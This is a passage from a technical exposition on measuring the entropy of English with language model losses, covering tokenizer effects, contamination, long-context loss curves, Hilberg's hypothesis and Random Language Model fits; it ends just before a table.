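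The rule of thumb of three to four characters per token leaves the result uncertain by a third. Anyone with the text and the tokenizer can count the exact ratio, as Scheibner and colleagues did for nine collections of English. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B averaged 4.79 characters per token on web text, 4.61 on Wikipedia, 4.03 on narratives and 3.93 on poems from Project Gutenberg. Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller relative of the model above, also averaged 4.03 on narratives, so 0.92 is probably the better conversion for the Reddit stories. The ratio has to come from the test text itself, because a loss of 3 bits per token is 0.63 bits per character on the web text and 0.76 on the poems.

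Many papers divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token / ln 2).

Bits per byte is almost the same as bits per character for English, but not for text in some other scripts. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that in UTF-8, the standard encoding, a character takes one byte in the Latin script, two in Arabic and three in Chinese, Japanese, Korean or the Devanagari script of Hindi. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues measured BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 1.21 bits per character on Chinese sentences and 0.80 on French ones. Per byte, the Chinese figure is about 0.4, while the French one is just under 0.8.

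### Longer tokens

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Normally it does not merge across spaces, so no token is longer than a word. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, lifted this restriction for the last part of the process, which produced tokens such as "by the way" and "in the long run". They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, the same vocabulary size and the same amount of computation, one with each kind of tokenizer. Multiplying their bits per byte by the bytes per token gives the loss per token:

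| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Bits per token | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 4.46 | 0.7465 | 3.33 | 10.1 |
| SuperBPE | 6.09 | 0.7482 | 4.56 | 23.5 |

The two models predict the text almost equally well, but the one with longer tokens has a 37% higher loss per token and more than twice the perplexity. This is because each of its tokens covers more text and so accounts for more of the total surprisal.

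Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, explains why the total loss should not change. If "York" always follows "New" in a collection, a good model that reads the words separately gives "York" a probability of 1 after "New". The second word then adds no surprisal, so making "New York" a single token saves no bits. In general, the probability of a sequence is the product of its conditional probabilities however the symbols are grouped, so a perfect model has the same total loss with every tokenizer.

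Real models are imperfect, and Kamper measured how much the choice of unit matters for small ones, using 960 hours of English audiobooks transcribed into phones (the individual sounds of speech). The same sequence of sounds can be split into phones, syllables, words or common phrases, and dividing the total surprisal by the duration of the recording gives bits per second, which can be compared across units. A transformer, the standard type of neural language model, with about 20 million parameters reached 28.07 bits per second with words and 29.56 with phones. Adding 5,000 common phrases to the word vocabulary raised the word figure to 29.27. A simpler model based on counts did best with words plus 200 phrases. At the average speaking rate in the recordings, the transformer's loss is about 3 bits per phone and 10 bits per word, but the two losses are nearly equal in bits per second.

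### What bits per byte leaves in

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although researchers often call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* using untrained models, which give every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 200,000, such a model has a loss of log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits per token. At 4.46 bytes per token, that is 3.9 bits per byte, whereas an untrained model that reads single bytes has a loss of 8. The difference arises because BPE builds its vocabulary from real text. Common words are single tokens, so a model that picks tokens at random produces them more often than a model that picks bytes at random. The loss of untrained models in bits per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

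The loss is still an upper bound on the entropy, because tokenizer and model together form one predictor. The tokenizer's contribution matters when someone attributes the whole difference between two systems to what the models learned. An alternative metric subtracts the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies from the model's loss. Tao and colleagues defended this metric in 2024, citing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the correlation came from pooling small models with large ones. When they removed the average for each model size, the correlation was 0.057.

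Bits per byte is also a poor guide to which of two models with different tokenizers does better on tasks. The SuperBPE model in the table above averaged 43.8% on 30 benchmarks and the BPE model 39.8%, although the BPE model had a slightly lower loss per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied one network that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's own text and the score on that benchmark ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics problems. They attribute part of this weak relationship to how surprisal adds up on multiple-choice questions. The surprisal of the correct answer includes the bits for giving one of the listed options at all and the bits for choosing the right one. Changing the tokenizer mostly affects the first part, which has no bearing on accuracy.

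### Many tokenizations of one string

The usual loss figure is the surprisal of the token sequence that the tokenizer produces, but other sequences spell the same text. In an example from Chirkova and colleagues, the vocabulary is a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, so the string "cab" can be split as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. The probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to these four sequences. If the model gives 0.0100 to cab and 0.0001 to each of the others, the usual figure is 6.64 bits, but the surprisal of the string is −log₂ 0.0103 = 6.60 bits.

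The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum of their probabilities is #P-hard, so the problem probably has no efficient general solution. Chirkova and colleagues therefore estimated the sum by sampling. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the loss fell from 1.108 to 1.103 bits per character. The reduction was below 0.5% for most texts and reached 2% for transcribed speeches. Rare words such as "temnospondyls" (extinct amphibians) contributed most, and common words contributed little because the standard tokenization had nearly all of their probability. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues found in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) that much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences that differ from the standard one by a single split token.

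The other tokenizations never occur in training data, because the tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. This lowered the loss of Llama 3.1 8B on a standard collection of English sentences from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per sentence. The reduction of 1.4 bits is the same for every text, and it implies that only about 38% of the model's probability (2^−1.4) is on texts with the standard tokenization throughout. The share is this low because a single unusual split anywhere in a long text makes its tokenization nonstandard. Both corrections lower the loss, so the uncorrected figure is still an upper bound, typically about 1% too high.

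### The choice of test text

Llama 3.3 70B's 0.92 bits per character on Reddit fiction is half as high again as the 0.60 bits per byte that Greene measured on news for Qwen3-14B, a model a fifth of the size. Nobody should conclude that the smaller model is better, because the texts are different. Chirkova and colleagues ran the same models on several kinds of text, always in sequences of 800 tokens. The losses, in bits per character, were:

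| Text | GPT-2 (about 125 million parameters) | BLOOM (1.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Wikipedia | 1.11 | not tested |
| Transcribed White House speeches | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| CNN news | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| C++ code | not tested | 0.61 |
| Python code | not tested | 0.51 |

BLOOM's loss on tweets is 3.5 times its loss on Python. BLOOM has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its loss is only 9% to 12% lower on the texts that both models predicted. Both models are old and small, and each code figure comes from a single repository, so the exact values matter less than the spread across texts. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* found the lowest loss on children's stories, a higher loss on fiction and the highest on modern poems.

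Test sets often mix such texts, and the average loss depends on the proportions. *Byte Language Models*, for example, uses a test set of 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Based on BLOOM's figures, raising the share of Python in a test set of news and Python from 10% to 50% would lower the loss from 0.82 to 0.68 bits per character.

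The training text matters as much. Kamper's small transformer, trained only on audiobook transcripts, needed 27.48 bits per second to encode the spelled-out words of the test recordings. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with about 150 times as many parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text, needed 25.26. Specialisation made up for most of the difference in size on this one kind of text, but the small model would be useless for predicting Python. *Learning to Learn a Language* describes a model trained only on synthetic sequences, which has to learn the patterns of a real text during the test. On source code it reached 1.54 bits per byte, against 2.40 for gzip. BLOOM, whose training text included twelve programming languages, needed a third as many bits per byte as that model on the Python repository it was tested on.

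Adding text of one kind to the training data can therefore lower the loss on that kind of text without making the model better in general. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that different kinds of text require some shared basic skills and some skills of their own. A model has limited capacity, so learning the special skills of one domain leaves less for the others, and the losses on all domains are linked. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits a separate curve for each target domain, with the proportions of the training mixture as inputs. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two kinds of formula. In one, the mixture changes only the floor that the loss approaches as data and parameters grow. In the other, it also changes how fast the loss falls. Because this floor changes with the training mixture,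 it can't be simply the entropy of the test text, which doesn't depend on the training data.

### Text the model has already seen

A model's loss on text it has memorised is not a bound on the entropy of English, and even a small overlap between the test set and the training data lowers the average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 bits per character on new text and 0.05 on text it has memorised. If it has memorised 2% of the test set from its training data, its average loss is 0.785. If it has memorised 10%, the average is 0.725, and the drop from 0.80 is about as large as the drop from GPT-2 to BLOOM on news.

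Recall is contamination when a model can predict a test passage only because the document it comes from was in the training data. Fixed expressions, software licences and famous quotations also appear in new documents, and knowing them makes those documents more predictable. An estimate of entropy should therefore reflect that knowledge.

It is often hard to rule out that a model saw the test text during training. The audiobooks in Kamper's experiment are readings of public-domain books that are widely available online, so Qwen2.5 may have seen the text, and its lead over the small model may be partly due to memorization. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of their four models on a filtered part of C4, a public collection of web pages, and also tested it on C4. That model still did worse than the other three, so any overlap did not give it a decisive advantage.

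The simplest safeguard against memorisation is to test a model on texts published after its training data ends, if that date is known. For Llama 3.2 1B it is December 2023. Alibaba has not published a date for Qwen3 8B, and Scheibner and colleagues could only guess at some time in 2024. When the date is unknown, the model's release date is the safe limit, and Greene used it for news. For code, Chirkova and colleagues chose newly released repositories. Recent texts can still give one model an advantage. On news from 2026, a model whose training data ends in 2025 will have been trained on more text about the people and events involved than one whose data ends in 2023, even if it has memorised none of the articles.

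### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two loss figures are comparable if they meet four conditions:

- The models predict the same documents, with the same capitals and punctuation. Kamper's transcripts had neither, so Qwen2.5 received a sample of text in that style before each test passage.
- Every document is later than the training data of both models, or later than both release dates if the developers have not said when the data ends.
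- The unit is the same. The safest method is to add up the surprisal of the whole text in bits and divide by its number of characters, which avoids any assumption about the length of a token.
- The models have the same amount of preceding text, measured in characters or bytes. Liu and colleagues gave their BPE model 4,096 tokens of context and their SuperBPE model 3,000, because both come to about 18,260 bytes. With 4,096 tokens each, the SuperBPE model would have seen a third more text.

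## How predictability grows with the length of the context

A model's loss falls as the context grows, so a fair comparison of two models gives both the same amount of preceding text. Shannon's subject saw at most 100 letters. Shannon estimated the entropy at about one bit per letter at that length, but he thought the redundancy might be even higher over paragraphs and chapters. He expected the figures at that scale to become erratic and to depend more on the kind of text. Testing whether the uncertainty levels off requires a predictor that can use thousands of characters.

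### Hilberg's rereading of Shannon

Shannon had figures for contexts of 0 to 14 letters and one more for 100. In 1990 the German electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg plotted them again with logarithmic scales on both axes and found that they lay roughly on a straight line, which is how a power law looks on such a plot. Dębowski (2018), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, puts the hypothesis into formulas. Let S(n) be the entropy of a stretch of n characters, which is the sum of the uncertainties F₁ to Fₙ. Hilberg's hypothesis is that

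S(n) ≈ B n^β, with β ≈ 1/2.

The uncertainty about the nth character is S(n) − S(n−1), which for large n is about βB n^(β−1). With β = 1/2, it falls as 1/√n, so it halves each time the context quadruples. The entropy rate is then zero, and a reader with unlimited earlier text could predict the next character with certainty. Dębowski calls this assumption unrealistic but adds that "we may be wrong."

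The exponent of one half was a rough estimate. As the context grows from zero to 100 letters, Shannon's upper bounds fall about as n^(−0.25) and his lower bounds about as n^(−0.36), which correspond to β of about 0.75 and 0.64, respectively.

Later authors have mostly kept the power law and added a term for a positive entropy rate H:

S(n) ≈ B n^β + H n.

The uncertainty about the next character now falls towards H instead of zero, and the first term sets how slowly it gets there. Both versions make the same prediction about two adjacent blocks of n characters. The mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing one block removes from the uncertainty about the other, is 2S(n) − S(2n). The terms with H cancel, which leaves

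2S(n) − S(2n) ≈ (2 − 2^β) B n^β.

So the shared information grows without limit, and measuring it cannot settle whether the entropy rate is zero.

A source with a finite number k of hidden states cannot produce such growth. Its past and future are independent given the current state, so the mutual information between them is at most log₂ k bits, or about 20 bits for a million states. If Hilberg's power law holds at all lengths, then English cannot be generated by a finite-state machine.

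In early work, Werner Ebeling and his collaborators counted strings of up to 30 letters in English and German and fitted β ≈ 1/2, B ≈ 3.1 bits and a limiting entropy H ≈ 0.4 bits per letter, according to Dębowski's *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law*. Extended to blocks of 10,000 letters, this formula gives each block an entropy of about 4,300 bits, of which it shares about 180 with its neighbour. But when Ebeling and Pöschel fitted a square-root law to *Moby Dick* and Grimm's tales in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, they assumed that the limiting entropy was small enough to ignore, and strings of 26 letters are too short to show whether it is 0.4 bits or zero.

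Compressors can handle longer texts. One can compress two blocks separately and then together, and use the saving to estimate their mutual information. The estimate tends to be too high, because a compressor that learns as it goes saves bits on the second block even when the blocks share only their letter frequencies. The exponent estimated this way is therefore an upper bound on β. Dębowski (2013), in *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture*, lowered this bound from 0.94 to 0.83 by replacing the common Lempel–Ziv compressor with a blend of models that start with short contexts and move to longer ones as data accumulate. Lempel–Ziv gives an exponent near 1 even for independent random letters, so its 0.94 was uninformative. The blend would give an exponent near 0 for any source in which each letter depends only on a fixed number of preceding letters, so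 the result of 0.83 for an English sample is evidence against such a source, but it does not show that β is above zero.

### Losses at contexts of up to 10,000 characters

In December 2025 Scheibner and colleagues published losses for contexts a hundred times longer than Shannon's. They used three publicly released models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and trained a fourth, with 1.7 billion parameters, on at most a hundredth as much text as the others.

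The main test used C4, a public collection of web pages. They kept only strings of at least 4,096 tokens (about 19,600 characters), cut a random number of characters, up to 100, from the start of each, and recorded the surprisal at every position. Each curve is an average over 30,000 strings. The curve for their own model is shorter because that model accepts only 2,048 tokens.

On C4, the loss of all four models kept falling up to the longest contexts. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models had almost identical losses, while the fourth had a higher loss that fell slightly more slowly. The decline is much slower than Hilberg's hypothesis suggests. If the uncertainty were one bit at 100 characters and fell as 1/√n, it would be 0.1 bits at 10,000, but the measured losses are several times higher. These results don't refute the hypothesis, because a loss is only an upper bound on the uncertainty,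 but they don't support an exponent of one half.

Scheibner and colleagues then ran OLMo 2 1B on other kinds of text. On Wikipedia, the loss also kept falling as the context grew past 1,000 characters, though more slowly than on C4. On poems from Project Gutenberg, it seemed to level off. The poetry strings were 2,048 tokens long, about 8,000 characters, which is longer than most short poems. If many strings contained several poems, the earlier poems would have helped little in predicting the later ones, and the plateau would partly reflect the length of the poems.

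As the context grew, the model predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty, and its uncertainty about the rest fell slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. Spelling and grammar did not produce this near certainty at short contexts.

*The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) reports a possibly related pattern in repeated strings. In a typical random sequence, the length of the longest repeated string grows as the logarithm of the text's length. In English, French and German texts, it grows roughly as the cube of the logarithm. If this continues indefinitely, the language has a conditional Rényi entropy rate of zero. Rényi entropy is a variant of entropy that gives extra weight to the most probable continuations. It never exceeds ordinary entropy, so the ordinary rate can still be positive. A text could contain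 long stretches that are almost fully predictable alongside others that are not.

Scheibner and colleagues saved copies of their own model at roughly equal intervals during training and tested each one on 78,960 strings from C4. The loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. The model learned nearby regularities first and only gradually learned to use distant text. A small fall in loss late in training can therefore come mostly from better predictions at long contexts.

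### From a falling loss to distant dependence

Scheibner and colleagues infer that characters depend directly on other characters almost 10,000 places away. The argument starts with a source of finite range. Suppose the probability of a whole text is a product of factors, and each factor involves only characters within R places of each other:

P(text) = (1/Z) exp(−V₁ − V₂ − … − V_R),

where Vₙ collects the terms that link characters up to n places apart and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reader who knows the last R characters gains nothing from earlier ones, because no factor reaches that far back. The uncertainty about the next character is then the same for every context longer than R. The source with two symbols from the first section has R = 1, and its lowest possible loss is flat from the second symbol onwards. A curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters would rule out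 any smaller R.

This argument concerns the true uncertainty, but the curves show losses, which also include the model's errors. Those errors can shrink as the context grows even if the true uncertainty stays flat. Suppose the two-symbol source repeats its last symbol with a fixed probability, and a model has only to infer from the context whether that probability is 0.8 or 0.9. The model's loss keeps falling for a hundred symbols or so, although each symbol depends only on the one before.

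The models do make errors of this kind at short contexts. Below 100 characters their results differ, although the rules of English spelling are the same for all of them. Training minimises the total loss over thousands of tokens, and mistakes in the first few dozen characters add little to that total. The measured losses at short contexts are therefore too high, so the full drop from 10 to 10,000 characters overstates how much the extra context improves prediction. The close agreement of three models beyond 1,000 characters is better evidence, but all three are transformers trained on large collections of web text and may share errors.

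The design also ties context length to position in the document. Every C4 string begins within about 100 characters of the start of its document, so a token with 8,000 characters of context is always about 8,000 characters into a web page. If the later parts of long pages were easier to predict, for example because they consist of lists or standard notices, the loss would fall along the page even if the model made no use of distant text. Separating the two effects requires predicting the same tokens with shorter and longer contexts. The Wikipedia data offer a partial check. The researchers cut long articles into several strings, so some strings begin in the middle of an article, and the loss still fell with context.

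### Entropy rate constancy

In 2002 Dmitriy Genzel and Eugene Charniak proposed "entropy rate constancy", the hypothesis that the average uncertainty about a word, given everything before it in the document, is the same at the beginning, middle and end. They reasoned that people take in information at a limited rate, so efficient writers spread it evenly. The name can be confusing because the entropy rate in information theory is a single number, while this hypothesis is about how uncertainty varies with position in a document. A language can have a well-defined entropy rate whether or not the hypothesis is true.

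Genzel and Charniak had no model that could use a whole document, so they tested a consequence. Let L be the last few words before a word X, and let C be all the earlier text. Then

H(X | C, L) = H(X | L) − I(X; C | L),

where the last term is the information about X that the earlier text adds to the nearby words. That term should grow as the document goes on. If the left-hand side stays constant, H(X | L) has to grow too, so a model that sees only nearby words should do worse later in the document. They found that it did. The rise does not establish constancy, however. If the distant text becomes useful faster than the nearby words become uninformative, the left-hand side falls.

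Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, measured the left-hand side directly. They trained trigram models on articles from the *New York Times*, other news sites and the Arabic newspaper *Al-Ittihad*, and compared them with versions of GPT-2 trained further on the same sources, using the first 500 tokens of each article. The trigram models' surprisal generally rose with position, as Genzel and Charniak had found. GPT-2's surprisal dropped sharply at the start. It then kept declining slowly in the *Times*, rose and stayed about level in the other English news, and rose slowly before falling in Arabic. The rise in the other English news occurred because the model was given each headline, which made the first words unusually easy to predict. Four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same decline on the *Times*.

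Verma and colleagues conclude that the data do not clearly support entropy rate constancy. They say a psychological version of the idea could still be true, since people remember earlier text imperfectly and a model with perfect access to it may not measure predictability as people experience it.

The trigram model's surprisal rises through a news article even though it always has two words of context, so later words are harder to predict from their neighbours. Easier text therefore does not explain why GPT-2's loss fell in the *Times*. If C4 pages behave like news, position alone would raise the loss, and the measured fall understates how much distant text helps prediction. But 500 tokens are about 2,000 characters, and C4 pages ten times that length may be very different from newspaper articles.

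### Correlations between distant characters

A check that needs no language model is to count pairs of characters. For a distance d, Scheibner and colleagues recorded how often character c occurs d places before character c′, and computed

I(d) = Σ Q_d(c, c′) log₂ [Q_d(c, c′) / (Q(c) Q(c′))],

where Q_d is the frequency of the pair and Q the frequency of a single character. This is the mutual information between two characters at distance d, and it is zero if they are independent. With 93 characters and about a billion pairs at each distance, the error from limited data is far below 0.0001 bits.

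On both C4 and Wikipedia, the mutual information drops steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, then continues as a weak tail for thousands. On C4, the tail falls roughly as d^(−0.12) over at least a hundredfold range of distances. On Wikipedia, the tail is smaller and drops more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters, which fits the slower decline in loss there.

Ebeling and Pöschel had reported that mutual information follows a power law with exponent −0.37 at distances of 25 to 1,000 letters in the two books they studied. Each book has little more than a million letters, and a sample that small produces spurious mutual information of about 0.0005 bits. With their constants, the power-law part is smaller than this even at 25 letters, so the billion pairs from C4 are much stronger evidence.

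Distant symbols can be correlated without depending directly on each other. In the two-symbol source, each symbol depends directly only on the previous one, but runs of repeats link symbols that are further apart. The mutual information is 0.53 bits between neighbours, 0.08 at a distance of 5, 0.008 at 10 and 0.0001 at 20. It never reaches zero, although earlier symbols don't help a reader who already knows the last one to predict the next. Direct and indirect dependence differ in how the mutual information declines with distance. In a chain of short links like this one, the decline is exponential, here about 36% per step. Scheibner and colleagues point out that, in simple one-dimensional models from physics, a power-law decline requires interactions whose strength also declines with distance as a power law. They call the C4 result suggestive.

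With an exponent of −0.12, the mutual information falls by only about 42% between 100 and 10,000 characters. A mixture of different documents would produce a tail that does not decline at all. For example, if some pages are full of digits and others have none, a digit makes other digits on the same page more likely at any distance. An almost flat tail is therefore also what we would expect if most of the correlation comes from properties of the whole page that change slowly along its length.

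### What a reader learns from a long context

Properties that stay fixed throughout a document are the main alternative to direct links between distant characters as an explanation for why predictability grows with context. Suppose that each document is a series of tosses of its own coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The tosses don't affect one another, but a reader doesn't know the bias and has to estimate it from the tosses so far. The reader's average uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit at the start, 0.777 bits after 10 tosses, 0.728 after 100 and 0.722 after 1,000. It keeps falling toward 0.721 bits, although distant tosses are connected only through the coin's bias.

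In real text, topic, style and author may act like the unknown coin. The finite-range argument shows that a description in terms of characters alone needs terms that reach across the whole document, but not what causes them. Averaging over an unknown coin produces such terms, so the argument does not rule out a hidden variable. Scheibner and colleagues treat the hidden variable as a serious alternative, but they note that, since the loss on C4 shows no plateau, text with a known topic and style would need an entropy of less than half a bit per character.

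The rate of decline can be used to test this idea. In the coin example, as for any source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, the gap to the final value shrinks as 1/n, because an estimate from n observations has an error of about 1/√n and the resulting increase in prediction loss grows as the square of the error. The mutual information between adjacent blocks then grows only as the logarithm of their length. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that Dębowski's blended compressor shows this logarithmic growth on sources with a fixed number of parameters, but a power law on natural language. A short list of topics and styles would thus not be enough to describe the hidden part of a text, which would need more and more detail as the text goes on.

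Dębowski constructed a source with this property and named it the Santa Fe process. It is a sequence of statements about an infinite list of yes-or-no facts whose values never change. Each statement gives the number and value of a randomly chosen fact. Fact k is chosen with probability proportional to k^(−1/β), so low-numbered facts come up often and high-numbered ones rarely. For β = 1/2 the probability is 0.61/k², and identifying the next statement's fact takes 2.36 bits on average. Its value adds 1 bit if the fact is new and nothing if an earlier statement gave it. The chance of a new fact is about 7% after 100 statements and 0.7% after 10,000. The uncertainty about the next statement therefore falls towards 2.36 bits, and the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier statements. Two adjacent blocks of 10,000 statements share about 81 bits of information.

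Dębowski's examples of such facts include the invented worlds of novels, history, geography and vocabulary, which texts mention repeatedly and mostly consistently. He also proved that the power law still holds if the facts change slowly enough. In the original version, the two blocks share only information about the facts, so one block doesn't help a reader who already knows every fact to predict the other. Language models have learned many widely known facts before the test begins, so what they can still learn from the context is mostly particular to the document, such as the name of a character or the subject of a court case. The Santa Fe process also illustrates the near certainty that Scheibner and colleagues observed, because the value of a fact is a coin toss until the text mentions it and certain afterwards, and the share of certain values grows with the context.

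### Random grammars

Hierarchical structure is another possible explanation. A grammar can generate a text as a tree, in which a starting symbol splits into two parts, each part splits again, and the last branches end in words. If one tree covers a whole document, a path of only about 2 log₂ d branches connects two words d places apart. If each branch preserves a fixed fraction of the correlation, the correlation falls as a power of d instead of exponentially. A decline as slow as d^(−0.12) would require each branch of a balanced tree to preserve about 98%.

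The physicist Eric De Giuli introduced the Random Language Model in 2019 to study grammars of this kind statistically. A rule replaces a hidden symbol, such as "noun phrase", with two hidden symbols or with a word. The model gives every possible rule a random weight instead of using the rules of English, and the theory predicts what text from a typical grammar looks like. A temperature-like parameter sets how unequal the weights are. At high temperature the output is close to random, and at low temperature the grammar uses a small share of its rules most of the time.

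Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, compared the low-temperature theory with the C4 curve of OLMo 2 1B. For long contexts, the theory's prediction for a context of K tokens is roughly

loss ≈ constant − ½ ln ln K (in nats per token).

The formula has two fitted parameters and matches the curve from about 130 tokens, or 600 characters, upwards. Its double logarithm changes extremely slowly, so squaring the context length, say from 1,000 tokens to a million, lowers the loss by half a bit per token. The formula would eventually give a negative loss, but a loss of 3 bits per token at 1,000 tokens would reach zero only at a context of 10¹⁹² tokens.

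Later in 2026 De Giuli, in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), fitted the same data with a different mechanism. In the basic model, sentences are independent of one another once the grammar is fixed, so earlier sentences could not help to predict later ones. De Giuli therefore gives each document a grammar of its own, a variation on a common one. Every rule has a switch, and the first use of the rule reveals how it is set in this document, which is worth one bit. The extra uncertainty at a given token then depends on how likely the token is to use a rule for the first time. New rules turn up ever more rarely, just as new words do, which gives

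loss ≈ floor + constant × K^(a−1).

This is the relaxed form of Hilberg's hypothesis with β = a, and the switches play the same role as the facts in the Santa Fe process. Researchers fit the same kind of curve, a power law above a floor, to describe how loss falls as training data and model size grow. The table gives De Giuli's results. Its floors are converted from nats per token because the printed values in bits per character appear to be mixed up among three of the models.

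| Model | Text | Exponent a | Floor (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | C4 | 0.363 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | C4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | C4 | 0.246 | 0.76 |
| Scheibner and colleagues' own model | C4 | 0.213 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Gutenberg poems | 0.331 | 1.20 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Wikipedia | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The fits are close over several powers of ten in context length, but we can learn little about language from them. De Giuli read the data off the published graphs by hand and adjusted some of the fits by eye. The losses of OLMo, Llama and Qwen on C4 are almost identical beyond 1,000 characters, yet their exponents range from 0.25 to 0.36, so the data do not determine the exponent well. The fitted grammars have between 53 and 139 hidden symbols, whereas the estimate from word frequencies is about 10,000. De Giuli found that the larger number fits equally well if a rule's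 first use reveals 0.05 bits instead of one. For Llama and Qwen, the measured loss is still falling where the fitted curve flattens. On Wikipedia the exponent is close to zero, which means a decline of nearly 1/K, about what a fixed number of unknown parameters would produce.

These floors also conflict with Scheibner and colleagues' figure of less than half a bit per character for the same curves, since a floor cannot lie above the data. The figures differ by a factor of about 1.44, the number of bits in a nat, so one of the two papers probably has the wrong units. De Giuli's reading is more plausible, because Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models had a loss of about 0.75 bits per byte, and a 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to do much better on web text. The upper bound from C4 would then be about 0.7 bits per character instead of 0.5.

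Both Random Language Model fits, a power law with a floor and a double logarithm without one, follow the measured curve for OLMo. Longer contexts could distinguish them, and Llama 3.2 1B accepts 128,000 tokens. Between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens, the double logarithm implies a further drop of about 0.07 bits per character, while the power law for OLMo implies about 0.01. The noise in the published curves is about 0.02 bits, so the difference should be measurable if the model can use that much text and enough documents of that length are available.

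## Which tokens gain from distant text

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a fall in loss with longer context does not show which tokens became easier to predict. The same fall could come from thousands of tokens each becoming slightly more probable, or from a few going from almost unpredictable to almost certain.

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens, the nearby words contain everything useful for predicting 950 of them, and a model's loss on each is 2 bits. The other 50 depend on an earlier passage, and the loss on each is 8 bits without that passage and 1 bit with it. A model that ignores the passage has a total loss of 950 × 2 + 50 × 8 = 2,300 bits, or 2.30 bits per token. A model that uses the passage has a total loss of 950 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 1,950 bits, or 1.95 bits per token. A model that ignores the passage but has learned local statistics better, so that its loss on the 950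 tokens is about 1.63 bits each, also has a total loss of about 1,950 bits.

The two models with a loss of 1.95 would perform very differently on a question about the passage. If the answer is a single token, the model that needs 1 bit to predict it would produce it half the time, and the model that needs 8 bits would produce it about once in 256 tries.

### Predicting the same token twice

To find the tokens that depend on distant text, researchers have a model predict each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last part of it, say 4,096 tokens. The gain from distant text is the difference between the two surprisals:

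gain = log₂ [q(w | long context) / q(w | short context)].

In the 1,000-token example, the gain is 7 bits for the 50 tokens and zero for the rest. The token and its position are the same in both runs, so the comparison also separates the effect of context from that of position in the document, which the C4 loss curves could not do.

For a model with the true probabilities, the average gain equals the information about the next token that the distant text adds to the nearby words, so it can't be negative, but the gain on a single token can be. Suppose the nearby words leave two continuations equally likely, and the distant text correctly shifts their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. In 80% of such cases the more likely token comes next and the gain is 0.68 bits. In the other 20%, the less likely token comes next and the gain is −1.32 bits. The average gain is 0.28 bits. If the distant text shifts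 the probabilities only to 0.52 and 0.48, then 52% of tokens become easier to predict, 48% become harder, and the average gain is about 0.001 bits. We should therefore expect a nearly even split between better and worse predictions where distant text adds very little information.

The gain also depends on the model. The text may contain the answer to a riddle 30,000 tokens back, but if the model fails to find it, the gain is zero.

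In 2018 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, dropped, shuffled and replaced earlier words in the text given to a recurrent network. The network used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling the words within the most recent sentence made its predictions much worse, but beyond about 50 tokens word order hardly mattered, so the network seemed to retain only a rough idea of the topic from more distant text. In 2021 Simeng Sun and colleagues tested two transformers that accepted 8,000 tokens, in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* Text more than 2,000 tokens back improved the predictions of only a small set of tokens, such as those the models could copy from it.

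### Small changes in most tokens

Later models accept far longer texts. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested Yi, YaRN and LongLoRA on six long books from Project Gutenberg. These models have 6 or 7 billion parameters, and their developers had extended their context to 100,000 tokens or more. The researchers repeatedly doubled the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens and counted how many tokens became more or less probable each time. The table gives the range across the three models. The last column converts their figures, which they call perplexity but are losses in nats.

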